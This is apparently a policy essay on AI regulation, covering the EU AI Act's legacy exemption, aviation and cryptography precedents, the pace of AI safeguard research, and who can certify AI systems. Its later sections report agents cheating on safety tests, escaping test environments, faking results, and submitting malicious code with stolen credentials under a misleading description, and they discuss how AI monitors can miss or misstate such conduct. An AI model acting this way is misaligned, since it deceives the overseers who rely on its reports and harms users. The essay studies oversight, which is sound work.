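A new recital, one of the explanatory notes that accompany an EU law, makes the exemption broader than it first appears. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling others of the same type and model without extra certification, as long as the design stays the same. A company could sell a single copy of a hiring system in November 2027, just before the rules start for such systems, and still be selling it in 2032 without ever having it assessed under the Act. Some critics think this gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline, according to HumanXAI's *The Commission's High-Risk AI Guidelines* (2026). The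 EU's two data protection bodies objected to exempting existing systems in 2021 and repeated their concern about the longer exemption, as Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports.

The exemption could also discourage the company from making its system safer after 2027. Suppose a better filter against discriminatory rankings becomes available in 2029. Installing it costs €20,000, and bringing the whole hiring system into line with the Act costs €300,000 (both figures are invented). If the filter counts as a significant change, the company loses its exemption and has to pay €320,000 in total. If the company leaves the system alone, it pays nothing and keeps the exemption.

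It is uncertain whether a new filter counts as a significant change. The European Commission's *Recital 177* treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", so the Act's ambiguity about safety improvements affects exempt systems too. The European Commission's *Recital 128* increases the doubt by counting any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The new recital protects further sales only while the design "remains unchanged", and that sentence omits the word "significant". A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company not to change the system.

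An exempt provider probably can't prepare for future safeguards by planning its changes in advance. The plan has to be part of an initial conformity assessment, and an exempt system has never had that assessment.

According to Recital 177, the exemption is meant to give companies time to adapt and let customers keep using their systems. If every old system had to comply on the same day, assessors might not cope, and some useful products would disappear because their makers could not afford the assessment. A provider may also improve its product because customers ask for it, whatever the law does. But legislators could have achieved the same aims without penalising improvements. They could have exempted changes that only strengthen a safeguard, provided the company notified the regulator and supplied test results to support the claim. Or they could have ended the exemption for everyone on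 a fixed date, as they did for systems intended for public authorities, so that leaving a system unchanged would only postpone the cost of compliance.

The exemption in Article 111 does not cover the Act's prohibitions, so an image generator that falls under the new ban on intimate images is not exempt, however long it has been on sale.

### An emergency software order for Airbus aircraft

Aviation regulators routinely require fixes to aircraft designs they have already certified. When they find a dangerous fault, they issue an airworthiness directive specifying what operators must repair and by when. No one may fly an affected aircraft without complying with the directive.

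On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 pitched down without a command from the crew, and the autopilot corrected it within seconds. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* reports that the aircraft was understood to be a JetBlue flight from Cancun to Newark, and that Airbus then found a weakness in the flight controls during periods of high solar radiation. In a preliminary assessment, the company identified the elevator aileron computer, which helps control pitch and roll, as a possible cause. In the worst case, a malfunction could move the elevators so sharply that the aircraft would exceed its structural limits.

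The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive on 28 November, 29 days after the incident. Operators had to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight after 29 November, but could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where engineers could do the work. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, the affected computers used a standard called L104, and the original directive required L103+ instead.

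The required version was therefore the older one. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that the software fix essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most, although some older aircraft needed new hardware. A rule requiring operators to always install the newest approved software would have left these aircraft with the fault. The July directive also allows later computers, provided that Airbus has approved them for installation and they are not the affected type.

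The American version shows how narrowly regulators can aim such an order. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that its directive covered 2,007 aircraft registered in the United States, of which only about 550 might need the change. It expected the work on each aircraft to take three hours and cost $255 in labour, excluding parts. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) explains that the agency skipped the usual prior consultation because of the danger to passengers, and asked for comments after the order took effect.

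The FAA acted because it had found an unsafe condition that was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. A competitor's better flight computer would not have met that test. The agency did require newer software for the Airbus A350, but again because the old design had a known fault. Hydraulic fluid had contaminated an electronic card on one aircraft, and the crew lost control of one wing surface. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2025) ordered operators in July 2025 to replace certain control modules. Airbus then developed a modification that removed the danger, and in December the FAA made the new software compulsory and prohibited earlier versions.

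An AI regulator could treat a safeguard shown not to work the way aircraft regulators treat a faulty part. If researchers found a serious hole in a filter that fifty companies had built into their products, the regulator could set a date by which all fifty had to install a specified repair or return to an earlier version. It would first have to know which products contained the filter. Aircraft regulators can look up part numbers and registrations, and AI providers would have to keep similar records. The repair might also be harder to specify, because a filter that works in one product may interfere with another.

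### The retirement of SHA-1

NIST, the US standards institute, phases out cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical procedures that protect data, more slowly. It announces that an algorithm is becoming too weak and gives the dates by which federal agencies must stop using it for particular purposes. An algorithm may be "acceptable", "deprecated" (agencies may use it but must accept some risk) or "disallowed". A further category, "legacy use", covers processing information that was already protected with the algorithm.

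SHA-1, which NIST published in 1995, turns a file of any length into a short code used to identify it. People who sign a file digitally usually sign this code instead of the whole file. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a malicious one with the same code, a signature on the harmless file will also be valid for the malicious one. In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu showed that finding two files with the same code would take much less computing than SHA-1's design implied, although nobody had yet produced such a pair.

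NIST responded in 2006 by telling agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures after 2010. It later softened this deadline, deprecating SHA-1 for new signatures from 2011 to 2013 and disallowing it after that. Agencies could still check old signatures. In February 2017, just over three years after the ban on new signatures took effect, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

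SHA-1 remained acceptable for some purposes that this attack did not threaten. On 15 December 2022, NIST announced that it would end those uses by 31 December 2030. After that date, federal agencies will not be able to buy cryptographic modules that still use SHA-1. NIST urged vendors to submit new modules early because submissions tend to pile up before a deadline and FIPS 140-3 validation was already slow.

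NIST's phase-out of SHA-1 resembles the surpassed filter more closely than the Airbus case does. When NIST set its first deadline, SHA-1 had not failed in practice, and stronger algorithms had been available for several years. The agency acted because the safety margin was shrinking, gave vendors time to switch and treated each use separately. An AI regulator could similarly deprecate a filter for new products in 2027, then disallow it for children's products in 2028 and for everything else in 2030.

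Cryptographers could estimate how much computing an attack on SHA-1 would need and how quickly that figure was falling. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for a chatbot's filter, which may go from apparently sound to useless when one person finds a new way around it. A timetable for retiring AI safeguards would therefore also need an emergency procedure.

### How fast AI safeguards change

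Arguments for short-lived approvals often start from the claim that AI safety methods now change within weeks. Research from 2026 gives this some support. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an AI agent that reduces safety failures in language models, including flattery and political bias, with little human help. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described using language models to research how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

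The most detailed evidence came in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery, invented claims and giving in to attempts to bypass safety training. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then tried again, using what it and the others had learned.

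The score measured how much of the distance to perfect performance a method covered on each safety test:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

By this measure, replacing the 2% filter with the 0.5% one would close 75% of the gap to a perfect pass rate, since the rate would rise from 98% to 99.5%. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on a single test. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

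The leading method for each of the ten faults also improved results on a safety test that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. On the seven faults with human-submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

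The comparison between human researchers and agents was uneven. The 28 humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. They also excluded 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs they monitored because the agents had cheated, for example by building training data that imitated the test. The work came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, so the company has an interest in the result.

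The target models in the main experiments were also small, with about two to seven billion parameters. In one early experiment closer to a commercial product, an agent trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples, and the retrained model scored nearly as well as the released model on the same ten faults. Chen and colleagues warn that this does not show that the retrained model was as well aligned overall.

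All ten faults already had public tests, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much other safety research relies on judgements that are hard for people to check, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that nobody notices. If a regulator treated each new result as the state of the art, it might end a sound approval in favour of a method that later failed. Faster research could increase the number of refuted safeguards as well as the number of better ones.

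There is much less evidence about products in use. Anthropic had a new classifier for Fable 5 in service 18 days after the government shut off access, so a developer can replace a safeguard within weeks when it has to. But that was an emergency repair, made after somebody had got around the existing safeguard. In the Future Society's sample, updates focused on safety and security averaged roughly one per developer every eleven months. Other updates may have contained new safeguards that the changelogs did not emphasise, and the rate could have risen since the sample ended in January 2025.

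"Within weeks" therefore fairly describes how quickly researchers can now produce new methods for well-defined faults, and how quickly some emergency repairs are made. Nobody has shown that developers routinely replace the safeguards in their products that fast. If an approval lapsed whenever a better method appeared, a provider might lose it several times before it could test and install a single replacement. The evidence better supports a yearly review of which safeguards count as state of the art, with notice before an old one loses its status. Safeguards shown not to work must be dealt with sooner, and the Airbus order shows that a regulator can require a repair within days once it knows what to fix.

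## Who is competent to certify an AI system as safe

Somebody has to judge whether an update is minor and whether a safeguard has stopped working. The developer usually knows its system best, but it profits from a favourable answer. Outside assessors have less reason to be lenient, but many depend on the developer for access, computing power or fees.

### Six parts of competence

The county benefits assistant from the earlier example shows what an assessor needs. The assessor has to know how language models fail, for instance that replacing one can change answers nobody meant to change. It also has to know the rules on disability benefits to tell a harmless omission from one that would make an applicant lose the claim. It needs separate skill in testing, because the test cases have to resemble real applications and the vendor must not see them beforehand. It needs access to the system and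 its records, and enough computing power to rerun the tests after each change. It also needs independence, so that it can fail the vendor without losing its income or its access.

Few organisations have all six. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues warn that a proper evaluation may need experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and say that auditors should also examine the incentives inside the company. The table compares typical organisations of each kind, though individual ones may be better or worse.

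| Assessor | Knowledge of the model | Knowledge of the field of use | Skill in testing | Access | Computing power | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best | Often weak outside its own products | Strong | Complete | Ample | None |
| Government institute | Good | Strong on security, weaker elsewhere | Strong | Mostly by agreement | Varies widely | Independent of developers, but answers to politicians |
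| Notified body | Limited so far | Strong in its own sector | Strong for conventional products | Legal right to documents and data | Usually little | Legal safeguards, but the provider pays |
| Non-profit evaluator | Good | Strong on a few severe risks | Strong | The developer decides | Often donated by the developer | May take no fee, but needs the developer's goodwill |
| Commercial auditor | Varies | Strong on company controls | Strong on records, newer to models | By contract | Has to buy it | The developer usually pays |

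Assessors could fill some of these gaps by working together. For a diagnostic system built on a general-purpose model, a notified body that knows medical devices could test the diagnoses and hire a specialist to examine the model. But one of them would have to take responsibility for the overall finding, including faults that appear only when systems interact, as in CERRE's hospital example.

### Staff and budgets

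The UK's AI Security Institute is among the best-funded public bodies that test frontier models. In 2025 it had an annual budget of about £66 million, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public supercomputers. Its American counterpart, CAISI, tests many of the same companies' models with far less money. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in the 2026 fiscal year.

The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them examine models, because the office also writes guidelines, supports research and promotes the use of AI. The Commission can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, set up on 1 June 2026. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the panel can issue an alert about a general-purpose model that presents a concrete risk across the EU, and the alert allows the Commission to use its investigative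 powers.

METR has a few dozen employees and relies mainly on donations. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund. These figures come from different years and cover different kinds of work, so they are only roughly comparable. All four organisations also compete with developers for the same small group of specialists, and the developers can pay much more.

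### Rules for the bodies that certify AI management

The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for private bodies that certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems.

A certification body has to show that its audit teams understand both AI and auditing. It also has to allow enough time for each audit, given the organisation's size and what it does with AI. Under the general standard, it may not sell consultancy on management systems, and must wait two years before certifying a system for which it carried out internal audits. National accreditation bodies check whether certifiers meet these requirements and can withdraw their accreditation.

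Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 is evidence that a body can audit how a company manages AI. It is much weaker evidence that the body could find a dangerous capability in a model, because certification under ISO/IEC 42001 does not depend on particular test results. A regulator that wanted someone to test models would need a different standard.

### California's register of auditors

California passed two laws about assessors in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public register, and SB 813 creates a voluntary higher rank.

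From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the law, which defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. A person, partnership or corporation can register without passing an examination. It has to give the state's Government Operations Agency:

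- its contact details and a description of its services in up to 500 words
- any accreditations it holds, and the California laws under which it conducts audits
- its standard operating procedure, with the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods.

The law requires an audit team to have the necessary knowledge and skills as a group. But the agency does not test for them before registering an auditor, and relies mainly on investigating complaints afterwards.

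The independence rules are more specific. Auditors may not assess their own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. They may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for its subject matter at the company being audited. People working on an audit can't seek a job with the company during the audit, but they can take one as soon as the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months.

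Licensed accountants count as meeting these rules, including the competence rule, if they follow their profession's own standards. That is reasonable for checking whether a company kept the records it promised, but accountants did not develop those standards for testing language models.

Every audit report must describe its limitations, including any important evidence the auditor could not get. The auditor must give the report to the company but doesn't have to publish it. In August 2025 the agency estimated that running an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals CAISI's entire 2026 budget.

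### Becoming an independent verification organisation

SB 813 lets the agency designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if it has demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and identifying the measures and methods for doing so. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires applicants to submit their qualifications and proposed methods. When it sets the criteria, the agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess risks, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. The company may pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the findings.

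The agency also has to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must cover misleading statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence.

On 18 September, Governor Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline after the order |
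|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Set up the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Registration becomes compulsory for covered audits | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

Neither law requires a new assessment when an assessed model changes. An IVO must report every year on changes to its own funding, governance and application, and registered auditors have 90 days to correct their entries. But a developer could replace a model the day after an audit, and nobody would have to withdraw or update the report.

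According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the June 2026 draft would have required the criteria to cover whether an IVO could verify that a system "will maintain" an appropriate level of risk, and whether it could decide when a system needed monitoring or periodic reassessment. The enacted law includes neither criterion.

Earlier versions of the bill linked certificates to legal protection. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the March 2025 version as giving civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows a version with weaker protection, in which a court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if its model was certified when the injury happened. The state would have designated certifiers for three years at a time, and a certifier could have decertified a model. A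 developer would have had a strong reason to keep its certificate current.

Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but not decisive. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A court could still ask whether the audited version caused the harm, so an old audit may not help a developer much, even without a rule on reassessment.

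### The cost of one investigation

METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how an outside assessor can depend on the company it investigates. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher on contract to METR worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, instead of the two they had planned, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The records covered about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Reading one message a minute would have taken about 146 eight-hour days of work, and the three investigators had 18 working days between them.

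The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. TNW reports that this took about $400,000 in model usage, which OpenAI supplied free. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them or misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. METR also could not run experiments on the unreleased model that was mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

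The findings can still be true despite these limits. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had not redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. But the inquiry covered mostly one week of activity, and OpenAI controlled the offices, the records and the computing power. If OpenAI had refused access to any of these, METR could have criticised the refusal but could not have done the work.

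Such inquiries would be expensive for a public assessor. The model usage alone cost 4% of CAISI's annual budget. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. At the same price, investigating all 44 would cost $17.6 million, although most would probably be cheaper. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

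METR's own security has also failed. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had stolen a key to a developer's models and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice partly because its normal tests use so much computing. The attacker used only publicly available models, but an assessor with access to unreleased ones would be an attractive target. This is a good reason for SB 813 to count cybersecurity as part of competence.

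### Staying on good terms with developers

Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit they are cautious about what they say. She reported hearing, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A non-profit that takes no fee can face this pressure too. For its first report on risks from AI agents inside companies, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR included.

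Developers' employees also have to decide how much to tell an outsider. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn. The company said they had improperly shared information, but thezvi treated this as only the ostensible reason.

If OpenAI's account is right, the case shows that staff need clear written rules on what they may tell an assessor. If the company used confidentiality as a pretext, employees would also need legal protection. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who report the auditor's misconduct, but not a developer's employees who speak to an auditor.

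### The case for licensed private assessors

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market in regulation. The government would set the outcomes that AI companies must achieve and license private bodies to make sure the companies do so. Each company would choose and pay one of these bodies, and a body that failed to deliver the outcomes could lose its licence.

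Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored SB 813, supports a similar scheme that would give developers who opt in some protection from liability. Hadfield and Fathom have both had some influence in California. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists Hadfield among the four experts the governor chose to advise on his executive order. Clark's company has a stake too, because it would be one of the scheme's customers.

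This approach is attractive when testing methods change quickly. Suppose the state requires a chatbot to refuse at least 97% of harmful requests. If researchers invent a better way to measure this, a private assessor can adopt it the following week, while an agency might have to amend a rule. Assessors would also have a reason to invent such methods, because a cheaper and more accurate test would win them business. The Assembly committee's analysis reports that Senator Jerry McNerney, who introduced SB 813, similarly hoped that independent experts could write standards that adapt to the technology.

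The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, objects that the assessors would compete on speed and price rather than thoroughness. A developer wants its certificate quickly and cheaply. An assessor that does more than the government's minimum takes longer and charges more, so it loses customers to one that does less.

In some markets, buyers discourage lenient assessment. People buying a building want a strict fire inspection because a fire could injure or kill them. Scholl argues that buyers of AI may prefer a lenient assessor because they would not bear all of the harm. A company that buys a powerful coding agent benefits from fewer restrictions, while the victims of a cyberattack may be people it has never dealt with.

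The threat of punishment may not change this. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of only $745,000. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, hopes that private assessors could keep technical facts separate from political decisions. Scholl doubts that too, because good evidence about vaccine safety has not kept vaccines out of politics.

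Competition on speed could make repeated testing faster without making it less honest when the state can check the results cheaply. If an assessor reports that the county's benefits assistant leaves out information in 8 of 300 applications, the state can rerun a sample and penalise the assessor if the figure is wrong. Scholl's objection is much stronger for rare disasters, because a careless assessor might collect fees for years before anyone discovered its mistake.

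### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks packaged home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to judge how risky the securities were. If one agency refused to give the top rating, AAA, the bank could try another.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that the credit rating agency Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 Moody's gave an average of 30 a day that rating, and 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA that year were later downgraded. The commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, the rating agencies' pursuit of market share, flawed computer models, too few staff and weak public oversight.

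This supports Scholl's account of the incentives, but changing who paid would not have corrected the models. Some agencies would probably have underestimated the danger even if nobody had pressured them. Likewise, an honest, independent AI assessor could still rely on a test that misses the fault.

Government policy also increased demand for ratings, because many financial rules depended on them. If a law required every developer to hold a certificate, assessors would have a similarly guaranteed market, whether or not customers valued their work. O'Shaughnessy warns that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment is only a legal requirement. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, thinks strong legal requirements can stop developers from testing for show.

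### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA lets employees of some aircraft manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw a unit of about 1,500 people who did this work. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

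During development, Boeing substantially increased how far MCAS could move the aircraft's stabiliser. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the company did not submit certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. FAA test-flight staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not. Part of the regulator was therefore working from an outdated description of the system.

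A House of Representatives committee also investigated and concluded that delegation had created conflicts of interest. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

The Boeing case is closer to self-assessment than to Fathom's scheme, since Boeing's employees were not competing for customers. But it is relevant to both, because it shows what can happen when a regulator delegates technical work and has too few experts to check it. A state that licensed IVOs would still need people who could recognise a poor assessment of a frontier model.

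### Pooled funding, assignment and revocable licences

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay assessors from a shared fund. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, Jefferson Public Radio reports. With a shared fund, a developer could no longer threaten to take its money elsewhere, although it might still control the assessors' access. The state could also assign the assessors so that developers couldn't choose lenient ones.

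The best evidence for combining the two comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. In a two-year experiment with the state regulator, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

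The experiment tested the reforms together, so it does not show how much each contributed. The repeated measurements were probably important, but measuring smoke from a chimney twice is easier than establishing twice that an AI agent is not hiding something. A regulator could still copy this approach for narrow tests such as the one on benefit applications.

Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. The regulator could restore some competition, based on accuracy, by giving assessors practice systems with known faults and assigning more work to those that find the most faults. The United States has never tried assignment for credit ratings. After the financial crisis, Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to study it, and the commission published its findings in 2012 but did not adopt a system.

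More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 urging developers to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the company's own safety staff and let the groups control what they publish. A developer would find it harder to influence several groups than one, but the few dozen organisations that do this work might not have enough people for this.

If licences were revocable, the state could directly threaten to remove a bad assessor. In November 2019, the FAA took back Boeing's authority to issue final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and began returning some of it only in September 2025. The FAA could do this because its own inspectors took over the work. With few qualified AI assessors, a state might hesitate to remove one, just as governments have avoided closing large accounting firms, according to Scholl.

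The regulator also has to decide what happens to certificates that a disqualified assessor has already issued. Under Article 36 of the EU's AI Act, properly issued certificates can stay valid for nine months after a notified body loses its designation, if the national authority confirms there is no risk and another body takes responsibility for them. SB 813 contains no such rule. Without one, disqualifying a large assessor could either disrupt many products at once or leave them with certificates that no assessor is responsible for.

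### Letting AI systems do some of the testing

AI could reduce the shortage of assessors by repeating tests after each update. When the right answer is clear, software can do this with little human help. It could run the same 300 kinds of benefit application through every new version and count the omissions, or measure changed decisions with Usama and Qadir's leakage test. People would still have to choose the cases, set the limits and replace tests that no longer work.

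An AI system is less reliable when it has to interpret another system's behaviour. During METR's inquiry, one AI analyst examined an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description. The analyst's account did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst reviewed the case for METR and suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. METR found no evidence that either analyst had lied, but a human who read only their summaries would have been misled.

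Checking a random sample of an AI assessor's work may not reveal the serious misbehaviour it missed. In a hypothetical case, an assessor reads 10,000 records, of which 100 contain serious misbehaviour. It catches 90 of these, raises no false alarms, and clears the other 9,910 records. If a person rereads 200 of the cleared records at random, the chance of finding at least one of the ten missed cases is about 18%. To raise that chance to 95%, the person would have to reread more than 2,500.

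Planting known examples takes less work. The human assessor could add 100 records of misbehaviour that people had confirmed, and count how many the AI assessor missed. If it missed ten, it would probably be missing real cases too. The planted records would have to be as subtle as the real ones, and the human assessor would have to replace them whenever the tested system or the AI assessor changed.

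A second model from another developer could provide a further check, since it may not share the first one's blind spots. But models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately. An AI assessor may also try to cheat, as some of Chen and colleagues' automated researchers did on their tests. For now, an assessor could reasonably let AI rerun fixed tests and select records for people to read. But a person should read the original records before the assessor clears a system that could cause serious harm.
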